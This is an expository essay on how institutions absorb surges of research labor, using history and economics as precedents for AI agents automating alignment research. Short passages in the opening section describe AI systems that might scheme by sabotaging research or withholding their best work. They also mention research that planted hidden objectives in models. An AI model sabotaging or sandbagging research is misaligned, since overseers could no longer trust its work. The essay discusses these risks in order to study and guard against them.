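# Absorptive capacity and historical surges in research labor as precedents for AI research labor

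## What does it mean for an institution to absorb a surge of research labor?

Research labor is work that produces research: calculating, experimenting, proving, coding, analyzing and writing. Occasionally an institution receives a surge of it, a rapid increase that far exceeds what its routines can handle. Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center in the Second World War, grew from a small staff to thousands within a few years. Structural biologists had spent decades working out the shapes of proteins one at a time when an AI system called AlphaFold gave them predictions for nearly every known protein. A surge strains an institution's absorptive capacity, which is management scholars' term for the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it.

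AI companies now plan to have AI systems do much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The field is young and has few experts, so AI labor could soon exceed human labor many times over. Nobody has dealt with this kind of surge before, but people have dealt with sudden increases in staff, equipment, funding and discoveries, and recorded what went wrong.

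### The plan to automate alignment research

Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models. For instance, researchers have trained a model on insecure code and found that it then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code. Others have planted a hidden objective in a model to see whether auditors could find it. Some alignment research involves no experiments. Researchers try to define concepts such as agency, criticize proposals that nobody can test yet, or assemble a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe enough to use.

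In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for giving this work to AI. Learning to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) safely may take an enormous amount of difficult work. There may be little time to do it, because AI systems that help develop better AI systems could accelerate progress. Human researchers are also slow and scarce. If capabilities advance at the speed of AI labor and safety at the speed of human labor, Carlsmith expects the humans to run out of time, unless the problem needs little work or somebody holds capabilities back.

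Carlsmith's immediate target is an "alignment MVP", a term adapted from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the MVP, and would then have much faster help with the remaining work. Perhaps people could build a safe superintelligence only with an MVP's help.

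None of this requires people to leave the process. Carlsmith reserves "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Before that point, people might let the AI systems work continuously, read the results as they appear, and step in when they see a problem, but somebody would still have to take in what the systems produce.

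Carlsmith thinks the plan could plausibly fail in several ways. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. The AI systems may scheme, meaning they work against their developers in pursuit of power, for example by sabotaging research or withholding their best work. Developers may also not provide enough time, staff, computing power or data. An error in a safety case for a very powerful system might leave no second attempt, whereas in ordinary AI development a team can try again after a failed training run.

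Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that many AI safety experts fear automating AI research because alignment may not keep pace with other capabilities. Carlsmith concedes that talk of using AI for safety could give companies cover for dangerous development and make everyone else complacent. But Carlsmith finds the alternatives no more comforting. They include hoping that alignment is easy or that dangerous systems are far off, pausing AI development worldwide for a long time, and using AI to work out how to run copies of human minds on computers.

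OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. The system would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI writes that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep up.

### How fast the labor is arriving

The same post contains the clearest measure of the current surge. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time.

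Kahn describes this number as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures running time. There were 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, counting every agent that ran in parallel. An agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in that time. The number can also understate output, since an agent may write in minutes what would take a person a day. It covers the whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the post does not give a separate figure for alignment.

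The direction is clear enough. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a second OpenAI post in November put daily running time at an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. That average may not have quite the same base as the August ratio, so the two don't make a reliable growth rate. Spending gives a better one. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' use of coding agents at the prices that outside customers pay. The median researcher's use fits that pace: it went from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. Few institutions have had to adjust to a supply of labor that doubles in a month. (What the agents have achieved with all this running time is a separate matter, which comes near the end.)

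### People, machines, money and finished results

A surge can bring an institution new people, machines, money or finished results, and each takes different work to absorb. New people need training and supervision. Machines need operators, and they often make the old division of labor pointless. Money has no effect until the institution finds people and equipment to spend it on. Finished results come without the experience of having produced them, so the recipients have to decide whether to believe them, and then whether to change anything because of them.

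Most of the historical cases involve more than one.

| Case | What arrived | Who had to absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| Human computing offices, where staff calculated by hand | People | The mathematicians and astronomers who planned the calculations |
| American research in the Second World War | Money and people | Universities, new laboratories and the armed forces |
| Bletchley Park | People, then machines as well | A small group of experienced codebreakers |
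| Operational research, the scientific study of military operations | Finished results, with a few scientists attached | Military commanders |
| Early electronic computers | Machines | Laboratories used to calculating by hand |
| The Apollo program | Money and people | NASA and its contractors |
| Volunteer crowds and open-source software | People and their finished contributions | Project scientists and software maintainers |
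| AlphaFold | Finished results, and the program that made them | Structural biologists |
| AI-generated mathematics in 2026 | Finished results | Mathematicians, journals and conferences |

AI research labor, meaning research done by AI systems, has something in common with every row. Like new staff, agents take instructions in ordinary language and often need correcting. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents are also machines. They need computing hardware, operators can start many copies at once, and the supply can stop overnight.

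Computing power can be moved from one use to another, like money in a budget, and somebody has to decide where it should go, as with a grant. In August, for example, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its Astra models, and within a week the computing power allocated to experiments with them fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved enough work to other models to make up for about 85 percent of the fall.

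Finally, agents deliver code, analyses and proofs that the recipient had no part in making. A manager who thinks of agents only as staff, or only as equipment, will therefore miss part of the problem. Hiring a thousand clerks teaches an office much more about supervision than about whether to trust a result that none of its staff produced.

### From labor to use

Absorption is the process of turning research labor into results that people have checked, understood and acted on. It has five stages: dividing the work, training, coordinating, checking the results and using them. The boundaries between stages are rough, and institutions go back and forth between stages, but we can use the same five to compare an observatory with a software project.

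Dividing the work means choosing the questions and breaking them into tasks the new workers can handle. At OpenAI, people still do most of this. The company sorted its agents' activity using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that splits AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents generated.

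Both the workers and their supervisors need training. The workers have to learn the task, which Carlsmith thinks may be harder in alignment than elsewhere because the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Somebody also has to build tools and interfaces around the models. The supervisors have to learn what to ask for. The heaviest tenth of users in OpenAI's research organization each used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day in mid-August, over ten times the median. Kahn takes the gap to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are still hesitant, though differences between jobs could explain some of it.

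When many workers are busy at once, someone has to coordinate them so that they don't duplicate or undo one another's work. The need for coordination grows with the number of tasks under way. The Rundown AI reports that by October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Agents can also reduce some of this burden. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where colleagues brought broken experiments, but attendance dropped during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That surely saved time, but it may also have removed one way for people to learn what their colleagues were struggling with.

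Carlsmith expects checking the work to cause the most trouble, at least with AI systems that are not scheming. A reader can judge whether a physics textbook is sound by working through its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking at who wrote and reviewed it, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. Most institutions rely on both. The process evidence is usually good among human colleagues, because they know one another and can mostly assume that a coworker is trying to get the answer right. That assumption is much weaker for AI systems, so institutions have to rely more on examining the work itself.

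How hard that examination is depends on the kind of research. It is easiest where a number measures success. Carlsmith also rates humanity's record as fairly strong in experimental science and mathematics, where new data or a formal argument can settle many disputes. The record is weak in philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have to rely mostly on thinking and arguing. Alignment research includes all these kinds of work, so Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first and using the resulting labor to improve the methods for checking the rest. In any field, extra labor does not automatically raise an institution's review capacity, which is the amount of work it can check to its own standard in a given time.

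The last stage is use. An institution has not absorbed a correct result until someone makes a different decision because of it. In alignment, that might mean training a model differently, delaying a release or abandoning a safety case. The Rundown AI gives a small example from Anthropic, whose AI model Claude diagnosed a fault in a software pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair. Claude then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, which had no effect until the engineer answered.

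These stages depend on one another, so extra labor at one can easily create a queue at the next. If a team produces a hundred results a week but can check only twenty, eighty more pile up every week unless the team lowers its standard or throws work away. If checking takes a fifth of the hours in a project and cannot go any faster, the project would finish at most five times faster even if AI did everything else instantly. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

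### What a precedent can show

A historical case can show how a division of labor let untrained people produce reliable tables, or why a commander ignored a sound finding. If the same bottleneck appears in institutions that otherwise have little in common, it is worth looking for in an AI company too. But we can't use these cases to estimate rates, because the time a wartime laboratory needed to double its staff is almost no guide to how quickly a research group can take on agents. We can't use them to estimate odds either, because historians write mostly about institutions that succeeded or failed memorably, and a handful of those is not a fair sample. The labor itself also differs. Carlsmith notes one of the more serious differences, which is that AI agents might deliberately sabotage their research, while the sciences built their good record of checking research without having to guard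 against much sabotage.

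## What limits how fast an organization can take in new people and knowledge?

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm can use outside knowledge only if it already knows a good deal about the subject, and that it gets much of that background by doing its own research. This makes using other people's findings expensive. Economists had long assumed that rivals could use a company's discoveries at almost no cost, because the company could not keep them entirely to itself. The article is about companies, but any institution facing a surge of results has the same problem, because its staff must understand a result before they can check or use it.

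New people also take up the time of experienced colleagues, who usually have other work to do.

### What an organization already knows

Cohen and Levinthal start with how individuals learn. People remember new things by connecting them to things they already know, so learning gets easier as knowledge builds up. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, because they already understood what many of the concepts were for. But if learners stop practicing one kind of problem before they have mastered it, little of what they learned carries over to the next kind.

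Breadth of knowledge matters as well as depth. When nobody knows which field the next useful idea will come from, people with varied backgrounds are more likely to know something related to it.

An organization can fail to learn even when its members are well prepared. Someone has to notice an outside result, and the result then has to reach a person who can use it, perhaps in a different department. Organizations often rely on gatekeepers, who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues. Gatekeepers are most valuable when the outside work is too technical or unfamiliar for everyone else to follow.

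But a good gatekeeper can't make up for colleagues who lack the background to understand what the gatekeeper translates for them. Gatekeepers also become less effective when a field is changing quickly and unpredictably. If it isn't clear which part of the organization a new finding matters to, a single gatekeeper will send some findings to the wrong place and overlook others. In these conditions, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside work. That takes time from many people, who have the least to spare during a surge.

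Colleagues also need a common language. A group with the same training and jargon can communicate quickly, but it may have trouble taking in knowledge from outside its specialty. At the extreme it develops not-invented-here syndrome, the tendency to undervalue or reject knowledge because it came from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal therefore favor partial overlap, in which people share enough knowledge to understand one another but differ enough to learn something new. As an example, they cite Japanese companies that rotated research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time.

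Cohen and Levinthal think hiring can speed up a firm's absorption of new knowledge only up to a point. To use sophisticated knowledge from outside, a firm needs people who understand both the science and the firm. Newly hired specialists don't yet know the firm's particular needs, its procedures, or whom to ask about what. Much of this is unwritten, and people learn it only by working there. A 1982 study by Denis Lee and Thomas Allen found considerable delays before new technical staff were integrated, particularly in product and process development.

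### Lockout

Because knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, an organization that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout and give two reasons for it. People who don't work in a field tend to miss the early signs that it is becoming important, so they see no reason to invest. If they notice later, they have more to learn than they would have at the start, and catching up costs more.

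By then, staying out may be the sensible choice. Lockout can result from decisions not to invest that each looked reasonable given what the managers knew. Cohen and Levinthal note that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to judge what more of it would be worth.

One of their examples is the calculator industry, where a number of firms left the market when electronic devices replaced electromechanical ones. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. A company can leave a market because prices collapse or because it has better uses for its money, even if its engineers understand the new technology.

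### A model of usable knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal also put the argument into a model. In its simplest form:

**usable knowledge = own R&D + (absorbed fraction × outside knowledge)**

Outside knowledge includes what leaks from competitors and what universities, government laboratories and other sources make available. The fraction of this knowledge that a firm absorbs rises with its own research and development (R&D) and falls when the knowledge is harder to learn. R&D therefore both produces new knowledge and helps the firm use knowledge from outside.

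Suppose two firms each do 10 units of R&D. Firm A is new to the field and absorbs a tenth of outside knowledge. Firm B has worked in the field for years and absorbs six tenths. Then the amount of outside knowledge rises from 20 units to 200.

| | Outside knowledge: 20 | Outside knowledge: 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A (absorbs a tenth) | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Firm B (absorbs six tenths) | 10 + 12 = 22 | 10 + 120 = 130 |

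Both firms gain, but the gap between them grows from 10 units to 100 even though neither has changed. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) applies the same reasoning to countries. Those near the technological frontier benefit from each further advance, while those with little absorptive capacity fall further behind. If a country's absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not strengthen its firms' incentive to catch up.

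The model probably overstates how much knowledge Firm B absorbs, because it assumes that the same staff who absorbed six tenths of 20 units can absorb six tenths of 200. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, call this unsatisfactory because the absorbed fraction depends only on the firm's own R&D, not on how much knowledge there is to absorb.

They also describe an alternative by the economists Morton Kamien and Israel Zang, in which the fraction shrinks as outside knowledge grows relative to the firm's own R&D. For knowledge of middling difficulty, the usable part is half the square root of own R&D multiplied by outside knowledge. With own R&D at 10, raising outside knowledge from 20 to 200 increases the usable part from about 7 to about 22, but the fraction absorbed falls from about 35 percent to about 11 percent. These numbers come from an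 assumed formula, not from data. Still, a falling fraction seems more realistic for a surge, since the people absorbing the knowledge have limited time.

### Testing the model

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested a prediction about R&D spending instead. If firms do R&D partly to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to learn.

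Cohen and Levinthal used Federal Trade Commission data on American manufacturing from 1975 to 1977, covering 1,719 business units in 318 firms and 151 lines of business. For each unit, they calculated R&D spending as a percentage of sales. They combined this with a survey in which R&D managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven scientific fields were to progress in their industry. The managers also rated the importance of outside sources such as universities and suppliers. They assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science, because basic researchers are not usually trying to solve the firm's problems.

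The results mostly fit. In one version of the analysis, R&D spending was higher by about 0.19 percent of sales for each extra point of relevance of a basic science, and lower by about 0.08 percent for each extra point of relevance of an applied science. The difference was statistically significant under all three estimation methods. Spending also rose more with the importance of universities than with that of government laboratories, and least with that of equipment suppliers, whose knowledge is the most closely tailored to firms' needs. Only some of these differences were statistically significant.

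Computer science was an exception. Cohen and Levinthal class it as an applied field, but its effect on spending was similar to that of some basic sciences. They suggest that the field was moving so fast that firms needed more research staff just to keep up. This explanation is plausible and matters for a surge, but they offered it after seeing the result.

They also found something that the old view of research as a free good cannot easily explain. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on R&D where they were less able to keep knowledge from their rivals. One would expect leaks to discourage research. If firms need research of their own to benefit from other people's leaks, however, more leaking can encourage it. (One of the estimation methods left this result just short of statistical significance.)

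All of this evidence concerns what firms spent, so it shows only indirectly what they learned. Industries that draw on basic science may spend more because basic science gives them more to develop. Later studies address learning more directly. Leahy and Neary find one by Katharine Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive. Wakelin used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure R&D spillovers from others. The innovators' exports responded more strongly to those spillovers, as we would expect if a firm's own innovation helps it use other firms' research.

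### Knowing about a result and acting on it

An organization can understand a finding and still not use it. Zahra and George's *Absorptive Capacity* (2002) distinguishes potential absorptive capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, from realized absorptive capacity, the ability to transform that knowledge into something the organization can use and then exploit it. A laboratory whose staff read every new paper but never change an experiment as a result has plenty of potential capacity but very little realized capacity.

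Zahra and George also describe what might move knowledge from one side to the other. A crisis inside the firm or a change in its market can prompt people to act on what they know, and regular contact between employees helps the knowledge move.

Absorptive capacity became a popular concept while its meaning remained imprecise. *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity* (Lane, Koka and Pathak, 2006) examined 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had come to take its existence and nature for granted. Only 64 of the papers discussed the concept fully, and four made a significant attempt to extend it. Most of the work also concentrated on R&D and neglected other kinds of knowledge, such as management techniques. This makes the concept hard to measure well. R&D spending is a convenient proxy, but a firm can spend heavily on its own research without using research done elsewhere.

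Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that the large statistical studies also missed the role of power. They followed three organizations through interviews and observation. One was WebCo, their name for an internet company of about 200 people that took over ten struggling competitors in three years.

The first four takeovers caused little trouble, because WebCo mostly acquired equipment and customers. The fifth company, "Wizard", had a better way of managing existing customers than WebCo did. WebCo's training manager wanted to adopt it and move away from cold calling, but the sales manager, who believed in direct sales, resisted. The training manager won the support of senior management and brought in key people from Wizard, and the sales manager and several sales agents left. Within a year, senior managers had lost enthusiasm for the training manager's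 way of integrating new companies, and the training manager had also left.

Everyone at WebCo could understand what Wizard did differently. They disagreed about adopting it because that would change who had influence and whose skills the company valued. One small company can't show how common this is, but the case shows that a useful idea can stall even after people understand it. The usual measures of absorptive capacity would not detect that.

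### Managers and the speed of growth

Theories of absorptive capacity deal with knowledge, but three decades before them the economist Edith Penrose studied growth in people, in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A growing firm needs more managers, and new managers have to learn how the firm works from existing ones. Those experienced managers have limited time, and the firm can't quickly get more of them because managers gain that experience only by working there. If the firm grows too fast anyway, its current operations suffer. This limit on a firm's growth rate is called the Penrose effect.

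The capacity to train newcomers limits how fast an organization can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. Suppose an institute has 10 experienced people who can each train two newcomers a year, and newcomers need a year before they can train anyone else. The institute can have 30 trained people after one year and 90 after two, but no amount of money can get it to 90 in one year.

Economists test for the Penrose effect by checking whether firms that grow quickly in one period slow down in the next. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005) looked at Japanese companies that had entered American industries. Rapid growth reduced growth in the next period in industries with a lot of unwritten know-how, where newcomers would depend most on experienced colleagues. It also did so in highly globalized or unionized industries.

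Andy Lockett and colleagues (2011) ran a larger test on 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996 and also found that growth through hiring slowed later growth. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. A Dutch firm that grew 10 percentage points faster in one year tended to grow about 4.4 points slower the next, other things equal. The slowdown was stronger in small firms.

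The pattern has now appeared in different countries and decades, but a slowdown doesn't prove that managers were short of time. A firm that hires many people one year may hire fewer the next simply because it has filled its vacancies. The method also compares each firm with its own average over a short period, typically about four years, which tends to exaggerate the slowdown because one unusually good year makes the others look poor. The Penrose effect is probably real, but the 4.4-point estimate is likely too high.

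Buying another company may ease the problem, because the company comes with its own managers. In Sweden, acquisitions increased later growth through hiring. In the Netherlands, they reduced it slightly at first, then increased it two to four years afterward. The best results came from moderately related companies, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect, since a very similar company brings little that is new and a very different one is hard to understand.

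### Why more people can slow a project down

The software engineer Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described a related problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. The team also has to divide the work again, and a larger team has to communicate more.

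Training newcomers can by itself delay a project. Suppose five programmers have ten days of work left, and five newcomers join them. For the first ten days the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of one programmer's time, so the original five do only half the remaining work. All ten people then need two and a half days to finish the rest, and the project ends two and a half days late. If there had been twenty days of work left, the same newcomers would have helped the project finish two and a half days early. Whether extra people help depends partly on whether there is enough time left for them to make up the work lost to training them.

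Adding people also adds communication work. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, each a possible channel of communication. Five people have 10 channels, ten have 45, and fifty have 1,225. Growing from five people to fifty therefore increases the number of possible channels more than a hundredfold.

Few projects need every pair to talk, and managers can organize the work so that most pairs don't have to. If the fifty people form ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 145 channels instead of 1,225: 100 inside the teams and 45 between the leaders. But this makes the leaders gatekeepers. A finding in one team reaches another only if two leaders recognize its importance, so the arrangement works best when the teams' tasks have little to do with one another. The formula counts possible conversations and doesn't predict how much work a group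 will get done.

### The arithmetic of checking

Even if new workers needed no training and never had to talk to anyone, somebody would still have to check their work. Suppose a group has ten researchers who each spend 20 hours a week checking results, and a proper check takes 5 hours. Those 200 hours give the group a review capacity of 40 results a week, however many arrive.

If 4,000 results arrived each week, the group would check one percent of them. To check them all, it would have to cut each check from 5 hours to 3 minutes, or find 1,000 researchers willing to give the same 20 hours. If a tenth of the results are valuable and the group picks what to check at random, it will find about four valuable results a week, the same as when only 40 arrived, and leave about 396 others unchecked.

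Sorting the results first and fully checking only the promising ones can help a great deal, but sorting also takes time. Skimming 4,000 results at two minutes each uses 133 of the 200 hours, which leaves enough for only 13 full checks. Choosing those 13 well from a two-minute look requires the kind of background knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal describe.

The 5-hour review time can also vary. A reviewer who knows the subject might need 5 hours while someone new to it needs 15, so a group of newcomers would review 13 results a week instead of 40. Better tools could reduce the time, and so could receiving results with well-organized data, code and reasoning.

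The group can also train more reviewers, but this takes time from the current ones. If two of the ten spend their checking hours on training, the group can check only 32 results a week until the new reviewers are ready.

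## Does adding researchers quickly produce proportionally more research?

Even if an institution can train newcomers and check their work, twice as many researchers may not produce twice as much research. They may compete for the same jobs, duplicate one another's work or publish more than their colleagues can read. Economists can't double the number of researchers in randomly chosen fields, so they look for natural experiments, in which events outside researchers' control expanded some fields much more than others.

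### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the Soviet period, the authorities restricted contact between Soviet and Western mathematicians, and the two groups came to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers in integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) used these differences to study the effect of the emigration that followed the collapse.

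"The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians" identified 336 Soviet mathematicians who settled in the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already publishing. They added only about 1 percent to the workforce, but from 1992 to 2008 they averaged 27 papers each, compared with about 7 for the Americans. In the ten fields where Soviet research had been strongest relative to American research, the newcomers' share of papers published in the United States rose to about 12 percent.

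Borjas and Doran calculated how closely the mix of fields in each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for Americans with high and low overlap. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with the newcomers in mind.

An American mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly would have lost about 0.13 papers a year compared with one whose fields were unrelated to it. Over 17 years, the loss would be 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output. But these are two extremes, and even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with the Soviet mix was 0.63, so the typical loss was much smaller.

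Among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap, the number of papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth also fell, by about a fifth. Those who wrote papers with the émigrés produced about as many top papers as before. Younger mathematicians with high overlap became much more likely to stop publishing.

Borjas and Doran also estimated how much the Americans would have published without the influx. From 1992 to 1999, the Americans published about 607 fewer papers a year than predicted from their earlier record, and the émigrés added about 371. The combined total of 9,245 papers a year was slightly below the predicted 9,482, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second method, covering the years up to 2008, put the total 284 papers a year above the prediction, which could also be due to chance.

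The Soviet newcomers had something to teach. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in America could help with, and then learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar ones. But the number of jobs barely changed. PhD-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all of them refused.

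Counting papers can miss an improvement in quality. Total citations rose slightly when Borjas and Doran included the émigrés, but the increase was not statistically significant. The émigrés may have replaced some ordinary theorems with a few that were more interesting.

### German Jewish chemists

An earlier migration seems to have had a very different effect. In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish professors from German universities, and some of them moved to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that patenting by American inventors increased by 31 percent in the émigré chemists' fields.

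Moser and colleagues traced 26 dismissed chemists who went on to work in the United States. They compared 60 patent categories that included the émigrés' patents with 106 that included patents only by other German chemists, and excluded the émigrés' own patents from the count. Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues also based an estimate on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. The chemists are unlikely to have chosen those fields with American prospects in mind. This estimate showed an even larger increase of 71 percent.

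Neither number is very firm. The effect shrinks when the analysis controls for each field's existing growth trend, and many of the year-by-year estimates lose statistical significance. The 26 people are also unlikely to account for the whole increase, because they were probably part of a wider movement that included younger chemists, many of whom patented in the same fields.

The increase came from people entering the émigrés' fields, while established inventors became no more productive. Each of these fields gained about 58 additional new inventors a year, and about 44 of them had never patented in any of the 166 categories. The émigrés' 47 co-inventors had 8 patents between them before 1933 and received 568 afterward. The effect also grew slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

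### Why the two cases differ

Neither study found that established researchers as a group gained from the newcomers, but the studies differ in what happened to everyone else. American mathematics had a nearly fixed number of research jobs and limited journal space, so one person's success often reduced another's chances. Chemists could also work in industry, and inventors weren't competing for a fixed number of patents. The émigré chemists seem to have entered fields where American invention was relatively weak, and those fields had room for the people the émigrés attracted.

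Differences in method may explain some of the contrast. Moser and colleagues counted all American inventors over nearly four decades. Borjas and Doran's totals cover the émigrés and the Americans who were already active, so they leave out people who entered mathematics later. In a separate analysis of doctoral students, Borjas and Doran found that students with Soviet advisers published more than others, but those whose American advisers worked in Soviet-dominated fields published less. The net effect seems to have been slightly negative.

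### Surges of money

Extra funding can run into similar limits. Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that this was a 76 percent increase after adjusting for general inflation, or 66 percent after adjusting for the faster inflation in biomedical research costs. The growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget's purchasing power for biomedical research was almost 11 percent lower than in 2004.

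Laboratories had used much of the money to hire postdocs, researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs. The number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. When the postdocs and new laboratory heads needed grants of their own, they faced much tougher competition. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for new projects under the NIH's main grant for individual scientists rose from 18,738 to 22,150, while awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612. The success rate dropped from 24.2 to 16.3 percent.

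A field can run into this trouble even if its funding never falls. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, 5 percent of whom leave each year, and it grows by 100 a year for five years, to 1,500. It needs 150 recruits in the first year and 170 in the fifth, but after that only 75 a year to stay at 1,500. Universities that expanded to train 170 people a year then have more than twice as many graduates as the field can take.

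Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that fast growth is more disruptive than slow growth, because setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of laboratories set up in a year, setting up five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while setting up one a year for five years causes 5. The square is an assumption, but the studies they cite find that research spending is expensive to adjust quickly.

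They found no clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. In a study they cite, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, and found that the grant had only a small effect on publications. But the scientists who missed out may have found money elsewhere, and nobody knows what American biology would have produced without the doubling. The evidence that the surge disrupted careers is much clearer than the evidence that it wasted money.

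Some of the money in any surge also goes into higher pay. Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes to salaries. The number of scientists can't rise quickly, so employers with more money bid up the pay of existing scientists. If a budget grows by 10 percent and pay rises by 3 percent, the budget buys only about 7 percent more labor.

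Goolsbee found that U.S. government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defense-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the study, civil and mining engineers, who did little defense work, saw no such raises. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that receive no government money. It should attract more people into science, but that takes years.

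### A formula for duplicated work

Economists often describe the production of new ideas with a formula like this:

**new ideas = constant × (research labor)^λ × (existing knowledge)^φ**

The power λ (lambda) determines how much extra labor helps. If it is 1, ten times the labor produces ten times the output. Economists often assume it is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ten teams racing to solve the same problem may produce only one solution. This loss is in addition to the time spent on training and communication that explains Brooks's law.

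| Power (λ) | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

The choice of exponent matters little when a field grows by a few percent, but a great deal when it grows a hundredfold. Economists have not settled on a value. Over long periods, the number of researchers, the stock of knowledge and perhaps the difficulty of the remaining problems all change together, which makes the effect of labor hard to isolate.

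Borjas and Doran did not estimate the power, but we can calculate it roughly from their totals. From 1992 to 2008, the émigrés' papers equaled about 5.7 percent of the output predicted without them, while total output was only about 3.8 percent above that prediction. If we treat the 5.7 percent as the increase in labor, adjusted for the newcomers' productivity, the power is about 0.66, though given the statistical error it could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.4. The same calculation for 1992 to 1999 gives a negative power, which would mean that extra researchers reduced total output. These estimates also don't separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of the job shortage.

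The formula may be wrong. Borjas and Doran quote the economist Charles Jones, who called it elegant but wrote in 2005 that "we have little reason to believe that it is correct." A power of 0.5 is therefore useful as an illustration rather than a measurement. The formula also treats labor and knowledge as separate, but the émigré chemists brought both, which could explain why so few people had such a large effect.

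### When a field publishes more than it can read

Research that doesn't duplicate other work still needs readers. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied how citation patterns change as fields grow. For each field and year, they measured the number of papers published, how unequally citations were spread among papers, and how stable the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was.

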